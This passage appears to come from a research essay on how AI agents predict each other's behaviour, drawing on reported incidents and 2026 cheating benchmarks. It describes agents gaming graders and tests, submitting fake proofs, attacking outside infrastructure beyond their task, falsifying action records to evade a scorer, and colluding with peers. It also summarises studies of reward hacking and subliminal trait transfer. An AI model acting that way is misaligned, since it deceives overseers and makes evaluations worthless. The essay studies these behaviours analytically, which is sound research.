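The agents also seemed to assume that the scorer would read the record of their actions but not their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. They raise the possibility that the models may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading their chains of thought because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them. If so, the agents' apparent belief about the scorer was partly a by-product of their own training.

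Hundreds of agents shared the mistake about the scorer, but most were copies of one model and they relied on the same paper, so their agreement was not independent evidence. The shared mistake was harmless or even useful for predicting one another. The argument put to KAM1196A was factually wrong, since a poisoned agent could still have passed, but it was a good argument to use because KAM1196A and the agent that made it held the same false belief. A forecaster could have correctly predicted a copy's behaviour by assuming that the copy shared its belief, even though the belief was false.

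### What the investigators could not check

Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so a forecaster almost never had to predict an agent with different habits. This makes the identification problem extreme in this incident.

Training may also account for some of the cooperation. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The investigators could not pursue this because it was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. It affects how we interpret the appeals and requests for help, because an agent that has learned to carry out requests from its peers will do so even if neither side has predicted the other.

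OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. This prevented the obvious follow-up test, which would be to put the model back in the same situation and change one fact, for example by telling the founder that the other agents have unrelated tasks.

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol because they had only six days on OpenAI's premises and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The model also chose most of the passages that people then looked at. It was too charitable, and it may also have made the agents' work look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. In one case, an analysis agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took KAM1196A's story, among others, from an AI analysis and could not check every detail.

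The record of who wrote what is more reliable. Wijk and colleagues had an analysis agent search for the action that produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action for 93 and identified a likely or certain author for six more. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, but all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. We can therefore be fairly confident that one agent sent a particular appeal to another, but much less confident about why it chose those words.

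### The earlier wiki incident

OpenAI's agents had done something similar a few weeks before. Outside researchers found about 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on public wikis between 11 May and 22 June, most on a little-used German site for software developers. The agents were answering timed questions about US statistics, and they used the wiki to share answers and warn one another about what came next. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers later found similar activity on other sites and believe a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face was responsible.

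One episode is a clear case of behavioural extrapolation. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, recounts how the agents noticed that a human moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order. They began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". They could do this by observing the order of the deletions, without knowing what the moderator wanted.

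It is still an open question how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that reinforcement learning may have built knowledge of the site into the model, so that later agents started with it. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, by the software company noze, calls the wiki a focal point, Thomas Schelling's term for a place where strangers meet without communicating because each works out what the others will find obvious. But it then explains the meeting by saying that models with the same training make the same move when they face the same problem, which leaves out the part of Schelling's account in which people think about each other. On either explanation, the agents could have met on the wiki without any of them predicting where the others would go.

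The researchers who studied the wiki could read the agents' posts but not their chains of thought. The posts show that some agents allowed for readers whose situation differed from their own. One asked any agent further along in the same series of questions to add what came next, and asked agents with a different series to say so.

### One hundred copies of Gemini

In September 2026 Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case study of cheating in a group of agents that could communicate. They asked 100 instances of Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library, which automatically stored every proof the grader accepted.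 The researchers told the agents that the grader would detect any cheating and give it no credit. Once one agent's proof of a conjecture had passed, no other agent could get credit for that conjecture.

The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then one of them, prover-theta, found a flaw in the grader that let it pass fake proofs. These went into the library like any others, and agents that were looking there for good ideas learned the trick from them. Within about 27 minutes, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

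| Group | Share | Noticed the cheating? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Yes | Cheated without holding back |
| Converts | 5% | Yes | Refused or hesitated, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Yes | Refused, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | No | Went on working on real proofs |

All 100 agents had the same weights, and most of the variation in the table comes from the 62 that never learned of the flaw. The variation therefore does not show that copies of a model have different characters. The honesty of those 62 agents is not evidence of what they would have done if they had known. A forecaster would have had to keep track of what they had seen to predict that they would keep working on real proofs.

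Of the 38 agents that did notice, 14 cheated and 24 refused. If each had used projection, predicting that another of the 38, chosen at random, would do what it did itself, the predictions would have been right on average (14 × 13 + 24 × 23) / (38 × 37), or about 52%, of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. A forecaster that knew the overall rate and always predicted refusal would have been right 63% of the time.

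Projection would have worked much better at OpenAI. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% joined in. If exactly 90% had joined, two agents chosen at random would have made the same choice about 82% of the time. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the agents faced different choices and those at OpenAI had already chosen to stay on a board devoted to cheating. But the two figures show that knowing that agents share weights is not enough to predict how well projection will work.

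The split in the DeepMind group could have several causes. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had the same core instructions but randomly assigned personas as specialists in different areas of mathematics. They also read different messages and found the fake proofs at different times. Even given identical text, two instances can sample different tokens. If every instance had a 37% chance of cheating once it noticed the flaw, we would expect about 14 of the 38 to cheat, even with no lasting difference between them.

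tbreak notes that the same split into cheaters, converts and whistleblowers appeared in independent runs. The split therefore seems to be a stable feature of this model in this situation, though that doesn't make any individual agent's role predictable. Persona would be a likely cause if the agent with a particular persona objected in every run, but chance or the order of events would be more likely if different agents objected each time.

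Group size may also matter. Quadir, writing for City St George's, describes a study in which groups of agents built from the same model and doing the same task reached opposite outcomes solely because one group was larger. A group could even settle on the opposite of what each agent would have chosen alone. In that case, an agent that assumed the group would choose what it would choose alone would mispredict both its own choice and those of nearly all the other agents.

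### Why some agents changed their minds

The converts are especially useful because their expectations changed during the run. Prover-mu at first took the threat of zero credit seriously. After it saw other agents' fake proofs pass, it wrote that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Calling the threat a bluff suggests that prover-mu was thinking about the organisers' intentions, since a bluff is an attempt to make someone believe something. But it could have predicted that the grader would accept another fake proof just by noticing that the grader had accepted the previous ones.

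Other converts were more concerned with their rivals. Prover-nu tried to beat the cheaters "with math alone" but gave up after the cheaters repeatedly took problems it was working on. Prover-zeta recorded an ethical dilemma, then cheated faster as the supply of problems shrank. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 472* that honest agents saw they were wasting their computing effort while the cheaters collected the credit. An agent could expect this to continue simply by extrapolating from the problems that had already disappeared. There were only five converts, so their reasons don't show how often agents reason this way.

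OpenAI's agents had also read that they would fail if they took an unintended route. They wrongly kept believing this, while the DeepMind converts correctly stopped believing a similar threat. The most obvious difference is the evidence each group had. The DeepMind agents could see accepted fakes in the library. OpenAI's agents shut down when they submitted their work, so they could not tell the others whether it had passed. Behavioural extrapolation requires some behaviour to observe, and without any, the OpenAI agents had to rely on what they had read.

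Seeing other agents break a rule could also make an agent less willing to follow it, without changing its view of the scorer. One of OpenAI's agents acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond its task, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". The agent used its peers' conduct as a justification and did not need to predict anything.

The whistleblowers provide the best evidence in this case that an agent considered what others knew. After prover-beta examined the library, it privately told three other agents that they had all been swindled. The Next Web quotes it as adding, "That’s why you can’t understand their math, there is no math!" Prover-beta believed that the other agents were confused by the math, and it told them why. It may have inferred their confusion from what they had been able to see, but they may have already told it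 they were confused, or it may have been confused by the same proofs and assumed they were too.

Another whistleblower, prover-phi, concluded that the organisers had planted the open problems to test whether agents would cheat. The Next Web calls this a correct guess, but also reports that the researchers had set out to study collaboration and nobody had planned to test for cheating. If nobody had planned such a test, prover-phi attributed to the organisers an intention they did not have, much as OpenAI's agents imagined a scorer that read their transcripts. The whistleblowers also sent complaints through a feedback channel that they thought reached the organisers, but nobody was monitoring it during the run.

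Having a way to report cheating may partly explain why Gemini agents did so and OpenAI's agents did not. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an OpenAI agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Some of those agents remarked that they had no way to report anything, whereas DeepMind had given its agents a channel for complaints. OpenAI's agents could also restrain one another. When one asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first complied. A forecaster that assumed each model would always behave as it did in its own incident could easily be wrong about how it would behave in the other.

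### What case reports can establish

Reports like these can show that something happened at least once, which is enough to reject some simple views. OpenAI's agents gave different advice to agents that had seen their flags than to agents that had not, so a single base rate for all agents cannot explain everything they did. The founder did not recognise the effect of its own message, so the agents did not reliably keep track of what others knew either.

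It is much harder to infer from an agent's words how it produced its forecast. There is some reason to think the chains of thought in the OpenAI case were candid. The agents put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues searched for attempts to doctor the reasoning as well and found none. The agents seem to have written their reasoning without an audience in mind.

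Even a candid record can leave out how a model predicted what its copy would do. The model might do this by projection, using whatever process would have led it to the same action, without writing anything like "I would do this, so they will too". Models have also learned many ways to describe mental states from human writing, and an agent may talk about what its "peers" want just because people on a team talk that way. Counting such phrases would therefore tend to overstate mental-state attribution and understate projection. noze makes a related point about human readers, citing Daniel Dennett's argument that we attribute beliefs and intentions to complex systems because doing so helps us predict them. We might describe the agents' messages in those terms even if the agents had used a simpler method.

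The published quotations also do not always give the agents' exact words. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to print only thirty verbatim excerpts, so they paraphrased others and marked where they were unsure of the meaning. The founder's mistaken remark about simultaneous discovery is one of the paraphrases. Paraphrasing hardly matters for most purposes, but a single word could change whether an agent seems to have thought that others had discovered messaging or merely that they were using it.

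Finally, we can't tell from these two cases how often agents predict one another correctly, or how often they would still do so if the other agent were less like them. The agents rarely stated how likely they thought it was that another agent would cheat, reply or object, so we have to infer their expectations from what they did. Reported examples also tend to be striking ones. An agent that wrongly assumed its neighbour had not read a message is more likely to be mentioned than one that assumed this correctly.

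## How often models cheat, and how alike they are

If nearly every agent cheats in some situation, a forecaster can predict cheating there without knowing anything about the agent. So we need to know how often models cheat and how much they differ before we credit a forecaster with insight. Several groups measured this in 2026, and their figures vary widely.

### Three measurements of cheating

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives models hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden flag while following set rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model cheats if it breaks those rules or goes outside the task's scope for a shortcut to the goal, for example by searching the web for the solution. All five models tested cheated in some runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*,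 gives the rates over 475 runs each: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another model to detect cheating, and that model may have missed cases.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 puzzles from hacking competitions. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 cheated at least once, and on average the models cheated on 33% of the puzzles. This is three times AISI's average, but the paper's definition of cheating was broad. In 161 of the 167 cases the model had searched the web for a solution, which the basic prompt did not forbid. When the prompt did forbid it, the rate fell to 18.6%, and a sterner prompt that threatened automatic failure lowered it to 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 65% to zero, while Qwen3 Coder Next stayed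 at 17% under all three prompts. Each model tried each puzzle only once per prompt, and Kouremetis and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from differences of four puzzles or fewer (about 17 percentage points).

The widest range of tasks comes from the Center for AI Safety. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CHEATBENCH*, built tasks that make it clear the agent should do its own work, then planted a clue to a way of cheating. For example, an agent that has to work out where a photograph was taken can find, in the photograph's metadata, the path to a file with the answer. It may notice the path, but it cheats if it tries to read the file. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each agent cheated, for five of the ten categories:

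| Agent | Maths research | Drawing | Knowledge work | Board games | Software | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 82 | 0 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 90 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 0 | 55 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 75 | 56 | 94 | 34 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 40 | 100 | 82 | 0 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 68 | 75 |
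| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 100 | 40 | 93 | 5 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

These rates come from tasks designed to tempt agents to cheat, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Phan and colleagues point out that even a low score only means that the agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

### What a fixed answer scores

A forecaster can often predict correctly whether a model will cheat without knowing anything about that model. Always answering "it will cheat" is right for all five of AISI's models, and for 21 of the 22 that Kouremetis and colleagues tested, if the question is whether a model will cheat at least once. If the question is about one particular run, that answer is right only 11% of the time on AISI's tests, and always answering "it won't" is right 89% of the time.

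Cheating is the more common outcome on CheatBench, so predicting "it will cheat" is right more often than predicting "it won't". We can calculate from the published rates how accurate some simple prediction rules would be. I leave out the sycophancy category, because its score isn't a rate of cheating, and weight all agents equally in each of the other nine.

| What the forecaster knows | What it predicts | Correct |
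|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cheating, every time | 62% |
| The category of task | The more common outcome in that category | 69% |
| Which agent it is | That agent's more common outcome | 72% |
| Both | That agent's more common outcome in that category | 87% |

A forecaster that was right 80% of the time on these tasks would beat always predicting cheating by 18 points, which is 47% of the possible 38-point improvement. But it would do worse than a lookup table of each agent's past cheating rates, the simplest form of behavioural extrapolation, which is right 87% of the time. Only accuracy above 87% would suggest that the forecaster knew more than the target's record, and even then it might only have noticed which tasks within a category were hardest.

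Forecasts given as probabilities need a baseline too. They are commonly measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where cheating counts as 1 and honesty as 0, and lower scores are better. On the CheatBench tasks, a forecaster that always gave a 100% chance of cheating would score 0.38. One that always gave 62% would score 0.24, although it also gives every agent the same forecast.

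### What models say they would do

A forecaster might try to beat these baselines by asking the target what it would do, or by asking itself. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used ideas from criminology to test whether models' answers to such questions match their behaviour.

Seven models first answered 200 workplace dilemmas each. In one, the model could mark a failing test as skipped so that the results looked clean. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut once in 700 answers. When asked to imagine having human impulses, such as stress and a drive for self-preservation, they chose it 64 times in 700, nearly all of them from DeepSeek and Qwen.

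Five of the models then wrote small programs. Each of the 20 tasks came with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a program for recognising palindromes had to ignore case and punctuation, but could pass one test only by rejecting "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agent was told to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Ozer and Nti counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests, which was forbidden, or wrote its program to pass the faulty test.

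| Model | Shortcuts chosen in 200 dilemmas | Cheated in 120 coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 103 |

Qwen3.7-Plus cheated in 83 runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 78. Ozer and Nti split the results for all five models by three levels of pressure, which gave 15 combinations, and ranked these by stated and by actual cheating. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.30, where 1 means they match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 27% of the time (p = 0.27). When they added two more models, which made 21 combinations, the correlation fell to 0.08.

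Fifteen combinations are too few to settle how strong the relationship is. Even if we treat them as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from roughly −0.25 to 0.70. But the three models in the table gave the same answers to the dilemmas and then behaved in opposite ways, which shows why it is hard to forecast behavior from those answers.

If GPT-5.6 predicted its copy's behavior from what it said about itself in the dilemmas, it would expect honesty from a copy that cheats 86% of the time. If Claude Opus 5.5 did the same, it would be right about its own copy, but with no more insight than GPT-5.6.

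The models may have been sincere about the dilemmas, where the shortcut was clear, but the coding tasks gave them two conflicting instructions. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. Confusion cannot be the whole explanation, however, because in 97% of the cheating runs the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted, and in 34% it called its own approach a hack or cheating.

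What a model writes during a task can also be misleading. Phan and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 5 reasoned that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action. Asking a model afterwards isn't reliable either, since AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Knowing what an agent believes may not be enough to predict whether it will cheat. When Ozer and Nti told agents that a human auditor would review every change to a file, Kimi K3's cheating rate fell from 95% to 43%. DeepSeek's fell only from 67% to 63%, although the share of its cheating runs in which it considered being caught rose from 18% to 53%. A forecaster that knew both agents expected an auditor would still have needed to know how much that expectation affected each agent's cheating.

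### How alike models' answers are

Similarity between models could make a forecast correct even where self-knowledge is poor. Most measurements of similarity use ordinary questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the questions that two models both got wrong in two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one collection, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, which covered 349 models and mostly had more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

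Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points after Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. However, random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably converge on them too.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that also allows for how accurate the models are. Their measure, CAPA, is

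(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. By chance, they would agree on the correct answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and on one of the three wrong answers with probability 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.03, so chance agreement is 0.52. If they actually agree with probability 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

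Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rises with capability, even between models from different developers. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models also tend to be more similar to a capable judge, which could explain part of this, but every judge still showed a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A judge without a key has to rely on how it would have answered, so this looks much like projection.

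Open-ended questions need a different measure, because two answers can express the same idea in different words. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each model 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

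Jiang and colleagues compare these numbers with the 0.1 to 0.2 they report for randomly paired answers, but most of those pairs answered different questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same question, and finds that 20% to 32% of them also exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but less than the original comparison suggested. Neither study compared models' answers with people's. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did so on creative tasks and found that models' answers resemble one another much more than people's do.

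Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. A forecaster could therefore predict another model's metaphor about four times in five by always guessing "a river". It might make that guess by projecting its own answer, by knowing what models usually say, or by knowing that the comparison is a cliché.

### Habits from a common source

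Models can become more alike when one is trained on another's output. Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), found that this can happen even when the data seems unrelated to the trait being passed on. They had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, write sequences of numbers. They filtered these and used them to train a "student" that started from the same base model, and the student became fonder of owls too. Harmful tendencies could pass on in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student had different base models.

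If two models start from nearly the same weights, training one to imitate numbers the other generates also tends to make it more like the other in unrelated ways. A tendency to cheat might spread this way within a family of models, and nobody reading the training data would notice. The models could then predict one another more accurately without having learned anything about each other.

Documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can have a related effect. In a 2025 experiment, *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, researchers at Anthropic trained some models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and others on invented documents that said it was not. Models trained on the first set became more likely to flatter users, and some tampered with the code that tested their work. The further training that developers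 normally use removed the most serious effects but not all of them.

The experiment examined only what the models did. Since such documents are about other AI systems, it is natural to infer that they would also change what a model expects of those systems. The same documents would then produce both the cheating and the expectation of cheating.

This makes projection harder to detect. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of tasks and predicts that other models will cheat on 20%. After it reads many reports of AI cheating, both figures rise to 50%. The model may be predicting others from its own habits, or it may have learned a new base rate from the reports and separately picked up the habit of cheating. Retraining a forecaster to change its behaviour can therefore be a misleading test for projection if the training text also describes how AI systems behave.

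Real incidents may become training text of this sort. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson thinks that accounts of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face will almost certainly enter future training data. He does not expect one incident to have a large effect, but thinks repeated incidents could strengthen models' tendency to form such groups. A later agent that left messages for its neighbours and expected replies might have learned to do so from accounts of this incident.

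### Where models differ

Models that give similar answers to exam questions may not cheat in similar ways. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, but neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relationship between capability and cheating. AISI concludes that cheating depends substantially on the details of a model's training.

CheatBench allows a rough comparison of the models' policy correlation, meaning how often two agents would act alike. If we treat each run as independent and average over the nine categories used above, the results are:

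| Pair of agents | Probability that both cheat or both don't |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 | 91% |
| Two instances of GPT-6 Astra | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 | 26% |

Gemini and Grok, the most similar pair, come from different companies. They agree partly because both cheat so often, and their overall rates alone would produce 72% agreement. The figure for the two Astra instances is probably too low, since copies given the same task are likely to agree more often than copies given different tasks from one category. Even so, a shared developer is clearly a weak basis for predicting that two models will cheat alike. Grok would be wrong roughly three times in four if it predicted Claude Opus 5.5's behaviour from its own.

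A developer's record in one test may not carry over to another. Anthropic's models had the lowest cheating rates in AISI's tests and never cheated on Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, but they cheated on 44% of the hacking competition puzzles under the basic prompt, more than any other company's models. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs in AISI's tests and 86% of runs on the coding tasks. The tests used different versions of Claude and defined cheating differently, but a company's or model's reputation could still mislead a forecaster.

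Records can also go out of date. Phan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro never cheated on the drawing or protein design tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash always did. A forecaster that had learned about Gemini mainly from text about the older model would have expected the newer one not to cheat.

Small changes in the setting also affect how much models cheat. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt reduced GPT-6 Astra's overall CheatBench score from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%. When Phan and colleagues replaced Muse Spark 1.3's usual harness, the software that runs it as an agent, with a general-purpose one, its average cheating rate rose from 42% to 97%. The weights had not changed, so a forecaster would have needed to know the harness as well as the model.

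## Experiments in which models predict themselves and other models

In the two incidents, agents rarely stated what they expected of one another, but an experimenter can ask a model for a forecast and check the answer. Most such experiments compare self-prediction, a model's forecast of its own behaviour, with cross-prediction, its forecast of a different model's behaviour. Researchers mainly want to know whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as the human example, since you can tell you are hungry without watching what you do.

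Projection depends on the forecaster's ability to predict its own behavior, so experiments on self-prediction show how well projection could work between copies that have read the same text.

### Training a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised the test that most later work follows. Their models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, are now long out of date, but the method is still in use:

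1. Give the target ordinary prompts and record its outputs.
2. Turn each output into a question about a hypothetical case. The question quotes the prompt and asks for some property of the answer the target would give, such as its second character, or whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option.
3. Train the target on these questions and the correct answers, so that it learns to predict itself.
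4. Train a second model on the same questions and answers, as facts about the target.
5. Ask both models about new prompts and compare their accuracy.

Both models had to answer immediately, because a model that could first write out its response would only need to read off the second character.

Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same data about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. If both models had relied only on that data, GPT-4o should have done at least as well. Binder and colleagues concluded that Llama was also using information about itself that the data did not contain.

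Binder and colleagues also took a model that had learned to predict itself and trained it further to change its behaviour, without giving it any new practice at self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour. They suggest that the model may run through its own response internally and use the result to work out the property it was asked to predict, which is very close to what simulation theorists think people do when they predict each other.

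Binder and colleagues found the self-prediction advantage on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones or on tasks unlike those in training. It was also missing for sycophancy, where the forecaster had to predict whether a user's opinion would sway the target's answer. Self-prediction was right 74.5% of the time and cross-prediction 76.5%. Sycophancy resembles cheating in that developers try to train it out, so this exception is more relevant to our question than most of the successes.

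Even the main result suggests that projection is a weak way to predict another model. A Llama that projected onto an exact copy of itself would have been wrong on more than half of these questions, despite training designed to teach it about itself.

### Self-knowledge or resemblance?

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) objected that Binder and colleagues had not accounted for how similar the models were. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and were trained on different data. Perhaps any model similar to Llama would predict it well, and Llama does best only because it is the most similar model to itself. A fairer test would compare Llama's predictions about itself with those of a nearly identical model.

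Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights, and gave them no extra training. They first measured what each model does. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, S₁ and S₂, and calculated how much more probable the model finds the first:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

They then asked the model in words which sentence was better, and used a similar method to measure how strongly it favoured one reply. If a model has access to its own preferences, its replies should match its own probabilities more closely than those of another model.

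They measured similarity in two ways. The first was a five-step ranking: the model itself, a model trained the same way from a different random starting point, the same model before or after it learned to follow instructions, another model from the same family, and an unrelated model. The second was the correlation between two models' direct preferences across all the sentence pairs, which can be calculated without knowing how the models were made.

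The replies correlated only weakly with the models' own probabilities, never above 0.25. They correlated about as well with a twin's probabilities. Only unrelated models did significantly worse on the five-step ranking, by just 0.03. When Song and colleagues controlled for the second measure of similarity, the replies no longer matched a model's own probabilities better than other models' probabilities. They repeated the experiment with a simpler task, choosing the next word in news stories, encyclopedia articles, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, and got the same result.

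The finding bears directly on projection because the questions never mentioned another model. Model A was only asked which sentence was better. Yet if its answers had been scored as forecasts of model B's, A would have appeared to predict B, and more accurately the more alike the two models were.

Suppose a forecaster predicts other models only by projecting its own behaviour onto them. If its forecasts have a correlation of k with its own behaviour, its own behaviour has a correlation of s with the target's, and its mistakes are random, then its forecasts have a correlation of k × s with the target's behaviour. With k = 0.25, that correlation is 0.25 when the forecaster predicts itself, about 0.24 for a twin with s = 0.95, and 0.15 for an unrelated model with s = 0.6. The correlation falls steadily as similarity falls, with no sudden jump when the target is the forecaster itself.

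Song and colleagues looked for a jump, so their test could also have missed a model that consulted its own preferences noisily. However, their data don't fit that explanation well either. In the grammar experiment, unrelated models scored about 0.05 higher, relative to the model itself, than their similarity would predict. The replies seem to have come largely from general knowledge of grammar, which all the models share.

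Song and colleagues used different tasks from Binder and colleagues and did no training. They acknowledge that larger commercial models might give a different result. Similarity could therefore explain the gap of nearly 17 points between Llama and GPT-4o, but nobody has shown that it does.

A second experiment clarifies what would count as privileged access. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when it had asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

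Song and colleagues propose that a process should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. By this standard, an agent that reads in its own log that it has cheated three times and expects to cheat again is using behavioural extrapolation rather than introspection, because another agent with the log could do the same.

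Some evidence suggests that models can detect their internal states in a stricter sense. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the pattern for a concept directly into a model's internal activity. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. But noticing an unexpected concept is very different from predicting one's own actions.

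### Predicting the effect of a change

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a particular edit to a prompt would change what a model did. An AI investigator looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested what caused it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 attempts it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

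Each experiment of this sort shows whether a claim such as "renaming the parameters would change the behaviour" is true. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit it described changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. They then trained two Qwen models to judge such claims about themselves.

To see whether the skill carried over, they tested the models on a kind of case that was not in the training data. A user describes a quarrel, gives an opinion about who was in the wrong, and asks for the model's verdict. The model agrees with the user. It then has to say whether its verdict would have been different without the user's opinion. The table shows how often each forecaster said yes:

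| Target | Forecaster | Said yes when the opinion had mattered | Said yes when it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, before training | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, after training | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, after training | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32% | 3% |

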